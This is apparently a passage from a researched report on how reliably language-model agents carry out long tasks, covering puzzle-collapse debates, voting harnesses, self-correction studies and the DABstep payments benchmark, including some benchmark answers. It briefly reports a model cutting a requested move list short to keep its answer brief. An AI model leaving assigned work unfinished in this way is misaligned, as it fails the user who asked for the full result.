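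Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the test for the failures. One objection was that long answers would exceed the 64,000-token limit, which leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most at about ten tokens per move. But most models had collapsed before nine disks, which take only 511 moves, and Lawsen acknowledges that this is far below the limit. His revised argument is that models choose to stop early. In another person's replication, a model had cut its list of moves short, saying it wanted to avoid making the answer too long. An agent that chooses to leave a long task unfinished has still failed its user. Stopping early may explain some of the failures and the shrinking reasoning, but it doesn't explain wrong moves within the answers.

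Lawsen's point about River Crossing is stronger. In this puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three and scored models on puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution, so those scores are meaningless. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism and states that, with a boat for $k$ people and $N$ pairs, a solution exists only if $k$ is at least 4 or $N$ is at most $2k - 1$. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs.

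The models' defenders can't explain failures on the smaller River Crossing puzzles by output limits or slowly accumulating errors. Three pairs can cross in a two-person boat in 11 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at this, typically after about four moves, even though it almost always completed the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi. This looks like a failure to find a plan, whereas the Tower of Hanoi results look mostly like failures of execution. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had fewer River Crossing examples to learn from because they are rarer on the web.

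Lawsen also changed the required output, asking four of the models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. He reports very high accuracy with under 5,000 tokens per answer, but ran too few trials to give a precise figure. The program generates all 32,767 moves, so the model doesn't have to write them out. This shows that the models could state the method, but it isn't strong evidence of planning ability, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. The change does bring the test closer to data analysis, where an agent writes code to add up a column instead of adding the numbers itself.

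Others objected that the models had no chance to act and see the result. *The STAR-XAI Protocol* (2025) attributes this objection to Khan and colleagues, who called the difference an "agentic gap". *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) measured such a gap in newer models by comparing direct answers to logic puzzles with repeated attempts that the model could check and revise. The gain reached 30 points for a model without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved four more of the same 84 puzzles, a gain of 4.8 points from 28.6% to 33.3%. Reasoning and checking thus seem to provide some of the same benefit. Even when it could check and revise its attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 left most of these puzzles unsolved.

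### A million steps without an error

If the failure is in execution, a better harness should be able to fix it without a better model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning, and made a separate set of calls for each move.

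Each call gives the model only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns one move and the resulting position. Without the rest of the history, earlier confusion can't spread. The harness samples at least three answers per move and continues until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that long or malformed answers were often wrong.

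Voting makes a huge difference over so many steps. Suppose a single answer is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. If the harness waits for a lead of $k$ votes, it picks the right answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If $p$ is 99.9%, roughly what the researchers measured, a run of a million steps without voting would have almost no chance of success. Waiting for a lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

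The number of moves per call matters too, because two answers count as the same vote only if all their moves match. At 99.9% accuracy per move, about 95% of 50-move answers would be entirely correct, compared with fewer than 1% of 5,000-move answers, so the harness would have to draw many more samples to reach a decision. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

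Their method works only if someone knows in advance what counts as a step and the current position contains everything that the next step depends on. Answers must also be easy to compare, and the right answer must be more common than any particular wrong one. Nobody has to check votes against the correct answers during the run, but the researchers needed known answers beforehand to measure the error rate and decide how many votes to collect. They wrote the strategy into the prompt and describe finding a good division automatically as an open problem, with only preliminary results on multiplying large numbers.

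The condition about wrong answers is the most fragile. If a model gets a step right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer just 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further. The Tower of Hanoi had hardly any steps like that. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, no step failed both times, though one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting.

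Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, in which two rows of $n$ pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They again gave the model the strategy. Calling the model separately for each step generally worked better than having it write many moves at once. But with 12 pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in only 16% of runs, even with voting. That puzzle takes 168 moves, whereas the other harness had completed a million with an older and smaller model.

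The difference arose because o4-mini's errors were concentrated on a few moves, where it was consistently wrong more than half the time. It almost never made mistakes on the other moves. On the few hard moves, voting selected the wrong answer, and later calls could not detect the mistake because each call saw only the current position. Different models mostly failed on different moves, so these were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle.

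Pushkin and Abbé address this by having the model look ahead. Their harness first collects several one-step answers and accepts them if they all agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to continue for eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and takes its votes from these longer answers. A bad move can lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which may prompt the model to revise it. With this change, o4-mini's success rate on the 12-piece puzzle rose from 16% to 56%, and it solved 76% of runs with 13 pieces, where one-step voting had failed completely.

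The look-ahead starts only when the answers disagree, so a mistake that the model makes every time goes undetected, however many votes the harness collects.

### How far these tasks resemble data analysis

Much of the execution in these experiments is work that a data-analysis agent would leave to a program, such as adding 2,000 numbers or writing out a thousand moves. Python doesn't lose track of a running total or become less accurate after an earlier mistake. Error rates from the dictionary task or the Tower of Hanoi therefore can't serve as estimates of how often an agent will make mistakes in an analysis.

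An agent still has to keep track of some things itself, such as which table contains the cleaned data, whether refunds have already been removed, and what the user meant by "March". This is more like keeping the running total than doing the additions. Self-conditioning could cause errors here too, since the agent's old code stays in its context and the agent may copy a faulty filter from one query to the next. The dictionary task suggests that the risk is smaller for agents built on reasoning models, but it tested this only with short numerical answers and with the earlier reasoning removed.

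Unlike most real analyses, the puzzles can also be checked exactly, because the position of the disks describes the situation completely and a simulator can check immediately whether a move is legal. Shojaee and colleagues note that such exact checking may not be possible in less structured fields. For example, no simulator would catch a filter that wrongly keeps the shop's refunded mugs.

If the million-step method were applied to the owner's question, voting on each step would not correct a wrong instruction. A harness could split the job into reading the orders, filtering them, joining the prices and adding up the values, and hold a vote on each. If the instruction for the second step is to keep the March orders, the votes will be unanimous for the same six rows, and the harness will report the wrong total, £438. If the instruction is to keep only the March orders that the shop has shipped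 or delivered, the total will be the correct £398, but whoever wrote that instruction will already have done the hard part, which is working out which orders to count.

An agent that succeeds with a supplied plan may therefore still be unable to make that plan itself, and agents do fail at planning on the payments questions in DABstep. DOLORES comes closer to planning for itself because it has to work out a new decomposition for each question, and its scores fell sharply without human examples to follow. But its benchmarks mostly involve finding facts in documents, where a missing link tends to leave a visible gap, such as a page with no entry for a daughter-in-law. An agent analyzing a table has less reason to notice that its plan is missing a step, because forgetting the definition of sales leaves no gap in the table.

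## Experiments on whether models can correct their own errors

Reviewing a finished answer can introduce errors as well as fix them, as can checking each step of a long task. To see which happens more often, researchers score a model's answers before and after the review.

### The accounting for one revision

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that a revision fixes, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The revision then changes accuracy by

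$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH$$

Suppose a model corrects a fraction $R$ = 20% of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $H$ = 5% of its right ones. If it starts at 80% accuracy, it gains 4 points and loses 4, so its accuracy doesn't change. If it starts at 95%, it gains 1 point and loses 4.75, ending almost 4 points lower. The break-even accuracy is $R/(R+H)$, here 80%, and a model that starts above it is more accurate if it keeps its first answers.

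### Early methods and the answer key

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a single model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback. The feedback and revision steps could repeat up to four times. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. The gains came on tasks such as making a reply more engaging or fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence. On maths word problems, no model gained more than 0.2 points, and in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain in maths exceeded 5 points.

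In *Reflexion* (2023), Shinn, Berman and colleagues let an agent attempt the same task several times. After each failure, the model wrote a note on what went wrong, and the harness added the latest notes to the context for the next attempt. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles. But the harness compared each answer with the correct one and allowed another attempt only if they differed. The model never saw the correct answer, but it also couldn't change an answer that was already right, so $H$ was zero by design.

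Huang and colleagues tested how much self-correction methods depended on access to the answer key. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 up to two rounds to revise their answers to school maths problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA). In one version, the test harness checked each answer against the key and stopped the revision once it was correct. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

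| Model and test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Every gain became a loss without the answer key. On CommonsenseQA, the key alone could explain most of GPT-3.5's improvement. Each question has five options, so picking an untried option at random after each wrong answer would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9% in two rounds. The GPT-4 figures are less precise because they come from samples of 200 questions.

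Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier comparisons. In a task that involved writing a sentence with given concepts, Self-Refine's feedback prompt contained requirements that its first prompt had left out. When they moved these requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first try, compared with the 67.0% that Self-Refine had reached after revision. Revising then lowered the score to 75.1%. Some studies also hadn't accounted for the extra responses their methods used. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers for two rounds scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

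Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned objections like these into criteria. They call a test unrealistic if it uses information nobody would have in practice, such as the correct answer, and unfair if the first answer is not the model's best effort, for example because the model may search the web only when revising. Using a code interpreter only for revision is fair, since the model can't easily use one before it has written any code. Their survey, which covers work up to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone enables self-correction in general tasks. Prompting alone did work on a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those where a model can check parts of the answer separately. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

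### Finding an error and fixing it

A model could fail to correct itself because it doesn't notice the error or because it can't repair it. To separate these causes, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, collected 2,186 pieces of step-by-step reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model. The tasks were simple, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. GPT-4 was the best model at identifying the first wrong step, but it was right only 52.9% of the time. On four of the five tasks, people without special expertise reviewed the same reasoning and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

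Tyen and colleagues then gave PaLM 2 the location of its first mistake and had it redo the reasoning from there. It fixed between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with between 5% and 22% when they chose the location at random. Giving the model the correct location therefore helped a lot, but most wrong answers stayed wrong.

Redoing a faulty step also made up to 11% of correct answers wrong, because some reasoning contains a mistake but still reaches the right result. For the object-tracking task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%. These rates are rough because most tasks had only 45 correct answers.

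Later work has had mixed success with finding errors. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), models struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution even with a correct solution for comparison. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports better results when a model writes its reasoning as separate steps and restarts from the last one it considers correct. Larger models located their errors more precisely. But the reported improvement of 15–31% again depended on a perfect verifier to identify which answers were wrong.

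In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, their own wrong reasoning along with the correct answer. Each model had to write a hint that didn't reveal the answer, then try the question again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only questions they had got wrong and so couldn't change a right answer to a wrong one. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or irrelevant statements.

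Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't find its mistake when shown the correct answer is unlikely to find it without that answer. This is plausible, but their test also requires the model to write a useful hint, which is harder than noticing an error. They limit their conclusion to small models.

### Newer tests of prompted revision

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Its results look much better than those of Huang and colleagues. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%. If CorrectBench kept that format, the first answers were worse than guesses,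 and some of the gain may come from a poor first prompt or from answers in an unusable form.

Its comparison of Reflexion with and without external tools is more informative. Reflexion lowered accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 11.2 points on HotpotQA without tools, but raised it by 3.4 and 7.2 points, respectively, with them.

Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet's corrections fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on three hard datasets. When the model wrote and answered questions to verify its own response, it fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 84%. When it looked up evidence on the web, it fixed 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%, for a break-even accuracy of about 91%.

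Stav and colleagues found that revision without tools worked best when the model could check an answer against conditions in the question. Their clearest example is SAT, where a model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check. All five models improved on SAT, from Mistral Large (34.6% to 65.0%) to Gemini 3 Pro Preview (97% to 100%), and none changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost slightly more right answers than it gained. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote, so part of the benefit could come from a second attempt.

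*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), the largest of these studies, tested 29 open models on GSM8K, yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) and questions on inferring causation from correlation (Corr2Cause). Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. The table applies the one-revision accounting to four results from the two studies.

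| Model and test | Source | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | Stav and colleagues | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | Stav and colleagues | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |

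The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with so many right answers that it changed more of them to wrong ones than it corrected.

The smaller model's 25.5-point gain is somewhat suspect. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17.4% of its first answers right, but CorrectBench reports a baseline of 81.6% for the same model on questions from the same dataset. The first answers in Zhang's experiment were therefore probably much worse than the model can produce, which makes the comparison unfair by Kamoi and colleagues' criteria.

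Zhang also tested whether a small classifier could decide when the model should revise its first answer, based on signals such as the model's confidence in that answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy and revising every answer gave 72.3%, while using the classifier gave 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the classifier it stayed at 56.1%. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that the training and test examples were separate in every case.

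The wording of the correction prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ, and all of them lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least, while prompts that pushed for a different answer made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A harness that routinely sends "Are you sure?" could therefore lower an agent's score even if the model stays the same.

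Models may correct their errors better if they restate the problem's variables and constraints before revising, instead of criticising their answer as in Self-Refine. Wan, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) on the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 38.8% to 87.8% with restatement but fell to 25.5% with Self-Refine. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, went from 84.7% to 85.7% with restatement and fell to 52.0% with Self-Refine. The shop's agent might likewise do better to restate which orders count as sales than to look for faults in its total, provided it has read the definition.

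### Training a model to correct itself

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) found two reasons why training a model on examples of wrong answers followed by right ones works poorly for teaching self-correction. A model trained on a fixed set of mistakes got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made after training. Models also learned to give their best answer first and then barely change it. Reinforcement learning on both the first and second answers led to the same habit, because a model can earn a high reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

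Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second attempts while penalising the model for changing how it writes first attempts, so that it has to learn to revise. The second rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second,

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one costs the same amount, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra.

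The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash this way and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model received no feedback on whether its first attempt was right.

| | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision used to lower the score by 11.2 points and now raises it by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone, and the model still failed to fix about 85% of its wrong ones. Results were better on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, where Gemini 1.0 Pro improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second without seeing any test results. Both training stages and the bonus contributed to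 the gains. On MATH, leaving out either the first stage or the bonus roughly halved the gain from revision.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that training on artificial errors didn't teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered a wide range of plausible mistakes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to train models to correct errors as they reason. The model first learns to prefer correct steps, then to mark a step as wrong and write a corrected one.

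### Reflection inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models often write "wait" and recheck their work without being prompted. Researchers disagree about how often this corrects an error.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged or moved from one correct answer to another. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

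Training on reflective text still improved accuracy. Kang and colleagues trained versions of two models on reasoning that stopped at either the first or the sixth possible answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The versions trained on longer reasoning were 4.05 points more accurate on average, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Seeing several routes to an answer may have taught the models more about solving problems than about correcting mistakes.

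Other studies also found that models rarely fix errors after their first answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) counted only five cases in which DeepSeek-R1 fixed a failed answer by checking it afterwards, and all five fixes were changes of format. In *FoE* (2026), Qwen-8B-thinking reflected 62.5% less often in its last solution to a problem than in its first.

The 2% figure understates how often models fix wrong answers, because most reflections follow an answer that is already right. A model whose accuracy rises from 80% to 83% after reflection has fixed at least 15% of its wrong answers. Kang and colleagues also don't count errors that a model catches before giving its first answer, and reflection may help most at that stage.

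To study those earlier corrections, researchers insert a mistake into the reasoning and let the model continue. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often still gave the correct final answer. This doesn't show that the models noticed the error, because, as *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out, a model may ignore the written mistake and reach the answer by some other route. An inserted error may also be easier for a model to notice than one it made itself, because its own errors fit its approach to the problem.

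Some evidence suggests that models can genuinely revise their answers when they reason through internal numerical states instead of text. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), a model switched from one settled answer to another on 32% of multiple-choice questions, and its accuracy was 34% higher on those questions than on the rest. The answer it dropped was usually the wrong option that most resembled the question's wording. Still, just over half of the switches ended at the right answer, and questions that prompt a switch may differ from others in ways that affect accuracy.

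These findings suggest that an agent built on a reasoning model may do much of its useful checking before it settles on an answer. If it has calculated the shop's March sales as £438, more reflection will probably not change that total.

### What running code adds

Running code helps with self-correction because some of the feedback flags only wrong answers. An agent that revises only after a crash can't spoil a right answer, because a program that crashes hasn't given one. For example, an agent might get 80% of questions right, crash on 8% and give wrong answers without crashing on the other 12%. If it repairs every crash correctly, its accuracy rises to 88%. If it then rereads all its answers, fixing 20% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones, its accuracy falls to 86%.

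An error message shows a model that it made a mistake, as the answer key did in the Reflexion experiment on HotpotQA, but only when code fails to run. To fix code that runs but produces a wrong result, the model needs feedback about that result. Shinn and colleagues had models write their own unit tests, which run the code on an example and compare the output with an expected value. With these tests, Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 on its own.

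HumanEval problems describe what the function should do, so a model can often work out the expected values from the question. In data analysis, a model may misunderstand the question in the same way in both its code and its test. If the agent thinks that refunded orders count as sales, its test will check for £438 and pass. The content of the feedback matters too. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong models failed to repair their code when they saw the test cases but not the desired outcomes.

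A check that doesn't depend on an expected total would be more useful. For example, counting the March orders by status would show that one of the six was refunded, which would give the model a reason to reconsider its filter. Either the model or the harness would have to request the count, and the model would still have to connect the refunded order with the shop's definition of sales.

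## DABstep: a benchmark of payments questions

Most of the difficulty in DABstep, the Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning, comes from connecting rows in a table with rules in a separate document. The payments company Adyen and Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, released it in February 2025. It has 450 questions modelled on the work of Adyen's own analysts, 72 easy and 378 hard. In the baseline tests of early 2025, the best model got 14.55% of the hard questions right. By September 2026, the top validated system on the public leaderboard had reached 89.95%, according to Ye (2026), in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*

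### The files and the questions

The agent receives seven files. One lists 138,236 card payments, and another lists about 1,000 fee rules. Three smaller tables cover the merchants (the businesses that take the payments), their lines of business and the countries of the banks that process their payments. A readme explains the columns of the payments table, and a manual of about 22,000 characters explains how fees work.

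The questions come from real work, but the data are artificial. In *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABStep)*, the post that launched the benchmark, Egg, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) explain that they generated the merchants, payments and fees and made fraud more common than normal.

An easy question usually needs one table. For example, the agent may have to find which card scheme (a network like Visa) had the highest average fraud rate in 2023. A hard question requires combining several tables with rules from the manual. For example, the agent may have to calculate how much a merchant's 2023 fees would have changed if the merchant had belonged to a different business category. The human-written solution to that question is 220 lines of code.

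The launch post gives a human score of 62% on the easy tasks, after more than three hours of work. It claims that Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, can exceed 90% on them with a single prompt, but the later paper by Egg and colleagues reports only 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. Neither source gives a human score for the hard tasks, so it is unclear how far the early models were below human level.

### One fee question from start to finish

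Each fee rule has an ID, a set of conditions and a price, which is a fixed amount plus a rate in ten-thousandths of the payment. The first rule in the file charges €0.10 plus a rate of 19, so the fee on a €50 payment would be €0.10 + €50 × 19/10,000 = €0.195. That rule applies only to non-credit payments on one card scheme, for merchants in eight business categories, with two of the possible letter codes for authorisation type. Other rules also depend on the merchant's monthly sales or fraud rate.

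Egg and colleagues published a full run by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on one hard task. The agent had to list the IDs of all fees that applied to a shop called Belles_cookbook_store on the tenth day of 2023. It took eight turns:

1. The agent lists the available files.
2. It loads the manual into its context.
3. It looks for the shop in the merchant file, but its code expects a different file structure and crashes.
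4. It fixes the code and finds the shop's business category, its account type and its capture delay, the time between approving a payment and collecting the money.
5. It prints a sample fee rule to see which conditions a rule can have.
6. It opens the payments table, finds no column called "date" and reads the readme.
7. It finds 37 payments on the right day, which fall into 17 combinations of card scheme, credit or non-credit, and authorisation code. It compares these with every fee rule and finds 32 matches.
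8. It submits the 32 IDs.

The answer is wrong because some of those 32 fees apply only when the merchant's monthly sales or fraud rate is within a certain range, and the agent never calculated either figure. To answer a question about 10 January, it needed the merchant's payments for all of January. Its code also didn't check capture delay or whether a payment stayed within one country, although the sample rule it had printed included both as conditions.

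The agent recovered from the crash in one turn. Leaving out the monthly figures, however, produced no error message, and a list of 32 IDs looks as plausible as a shorter one. The agent had the information it needed, because the manual had been in its context since the second turn. This was a failure of decomposition, since the agent left a necessary step out of its plan.

### Scoring numbers, lists and text

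Every DABstep question has exactly one correct answer. The scoring program sorts the items in a list unless their order matters, then checks that the list has the same number of items as the correct answer and that every item matches. The 32 IDs would therefore have scored zero even if 31 of them had been right. For text, the program ignores capitalization and punctuation, and accepts small spelling differences if the answer is more than 95% similar to the correct one.

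For numeric answers, the paper's text gives a tolerance of 0.0001 as an example, but the pseudocode in its appendix uses 0.01. The difference matters in one task that Ye examined, where the agent has to find the average fee that NexPay, an invented card scheme, would charge for a €50 credit payment. The right answer is 0.352294. An agent gets 0.353053 if it uses only the fee rules marked as credit and drops those where that field is blank. According to the manual, a blank means that the rule applies to every value, so the agent should have kept those rules. The two answers differ by less than 0.001, so a tolerance of 0.01 would accept the wrong one, while a tolerance of 0.0001 would reject it.

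Ye used a copy of DABstep's own scoring program, which rejected it. Ye explains that the program rounds the submitted answer and the correct one to the precision of the less precise of the two before comparing them. If this is literally true, an agent that answered 0.35 would pass whichever method it had used, because the results of both methods round to 0.35.

Egg and colleagues tested their scoring method on 75 model answers that two people had marked independently. The method agreed with the final human verdict on all 75. This is good evidence that it works on ordinary answers, though with a sample this small the true error rate could still be about 4%.

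### The baselines of early 2025

The first scores came from a deliberately simple harness that gave the model the files, a Python tool and a generic prompt, and left all other decisions to the model. Most models ran in a ReAct loop, but several reasoning models received a separate prompt that suited them better. The table shows some of the results, with the number of hard tasks solved calculated from the percentages.

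| Model | Prompt | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Hard tasks solved, of 378 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | reasoning | 76.39% | 14.55% | 55 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ReAct | 75.00% | 13.76% | 52 |
| o3-mini | reasoning | 72.22% | 13.76% | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 66.67% | 12.70% | 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 80.56% | 12.43% | 47 |
| o1 | reasoning | 69.44% | 11.11% | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | ReAct | 77.78% | 5.03% | 19 |

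o4-mini's lead over the next two models was only three tasks. Doing well on easy tasks was no guarantee of doing well on hard ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku beat o4-mini on the easy tasks but solved about a third as many hard ones, and across all the baselines the correlation between the two scores was 0.49.

Task length alone doesn't explain the drop. Egg and colleagues give one easy example that takes at least three steps and one hard example that takes at least six. If o4-mini's 76% on easy tasks came from three equally reliable steps, each step would succeed 91% of the time and a six-step task 58% of the time. Success would fall to 14.55% only with 21 or 22 such steps. The hard tasks therefore probably contain harder steps, such as working out that a fee depends on monthly fraud.

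The harness also limited runs to ten steps. The paper does not make clear whether the reasoning models were exempt from this limit, from the ReAct prompt or from both. The limit did apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which used eight of its ten steps on the cookbook shop without calculating the monthly figures. A correct run would have had little room for mistakes. Egg and colleagues report no comparison with a higher limit, so it is unknown how many tasks failed because of the limit.

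In the paper, the researchers describe the scores as a lower bound because they had not optimised the prompts. They also argue that this minimal setup makes the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than the quality of the software around them. But even a simple harness affects the score. In the launch tests, reasoning models got 0% with the ReAct prompt that worked well for other models. They left code blocks unclosed, misused tools or tried to answer in a single turn. After the researchers revised the prompt several times, o3-mini scored 16% on the hard tasks, the best result at launch. The June 2025 paper reports 13.76% for o3-mini. The score of zero clearly did not measure o3-mini's ability to analyse data, and the later scores may also understate it.

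### How the scores have risen

*Data Agents* (2026) reports hard-task scores of 19.84% for Claude 4 Sonnet in a ReAct loop and, for two purpose-built systems, 45.24% (DS-PlaVer) and 50.79% (DataAgent). By September 2026, the top two validated systems had reached 89.95% and 87.57%. The builders of the leading system prepared functions in advance and checked them against the benchmark's correct answers. *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers*, a June 2026 blog post from the database company MotherDuck, reports 100% after its author tuned a layer of rules against the test until no errors remained.

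Newer models account for some of the rise. Ye gave four models from 2026 the manual in their prompt, tools for querying the data, and up to 40 tool calls per task. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 50.3% of 332 hard tasks correctly, more than three times o4-mini's score, but Claude Sonnet 5 got only 23.8%. Both percentages are probably a few points too high because Ye had to reconstruct the answer key. Neither model is among the strongest of November 2026, so these scores don't show what the best current models could do with just the manual.

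### What went wrong in the early runs

Egg and colleagues read the failed runs and often found problems with planning. Agents started calculating before they had read the parts of the manual that defined the terms, left out intermediate calculations, or made up a plan that did not fit the task. Agents usually followed a formula that the manual spelled out, but they were much more likely to fail when a rule was only implied or when they had to combine several rules that the manual didn't explicitly link.

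Other failures had little to do with the analysis. Some agents wrote a conversational reply where the task required a number, and others rounded incorrectly or used the wrong separator in a list. The researchers also noticed that agents wrote less efficient code on harder tasks, looping through rows one at a time when a single command would have grouped them. Such code can still give the right answer, but it may take longer to run.

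The DABstep paper does not report how often each kind of failure occurred. Its observations therefore show that agents made all these mistakes, but not how much reducing any one kind, such as formatting errors, would raise the score.

Egg and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the missed implied rules. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate pieces of text. The researchers suggest that attention mainly picks up similarity in wording and context. It may therefore miss a connection between two ideas that the text expresses very differently. The researchers call their observations preliminary and ran no experiment to test this explanation. The step limit or the generic prompt could also have contributed, and the paper does not separate these causes.

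Later results weaken the case that attention is a fixed barrier. Newer models still rely on it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved about half of the hard tasks with the manual in its prompt. Agents also miss explicit rules. In the NexPay task, an agent with the whole manual in its prompt dropped the rows with a blank field, even though the manual defines what a blank means. Ye suggests that the rule was hard to use because it was buried in a long prompt, since agents applied the fee rules far more often when they could look them up individually.

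### Twenty-three questions in 378 versions

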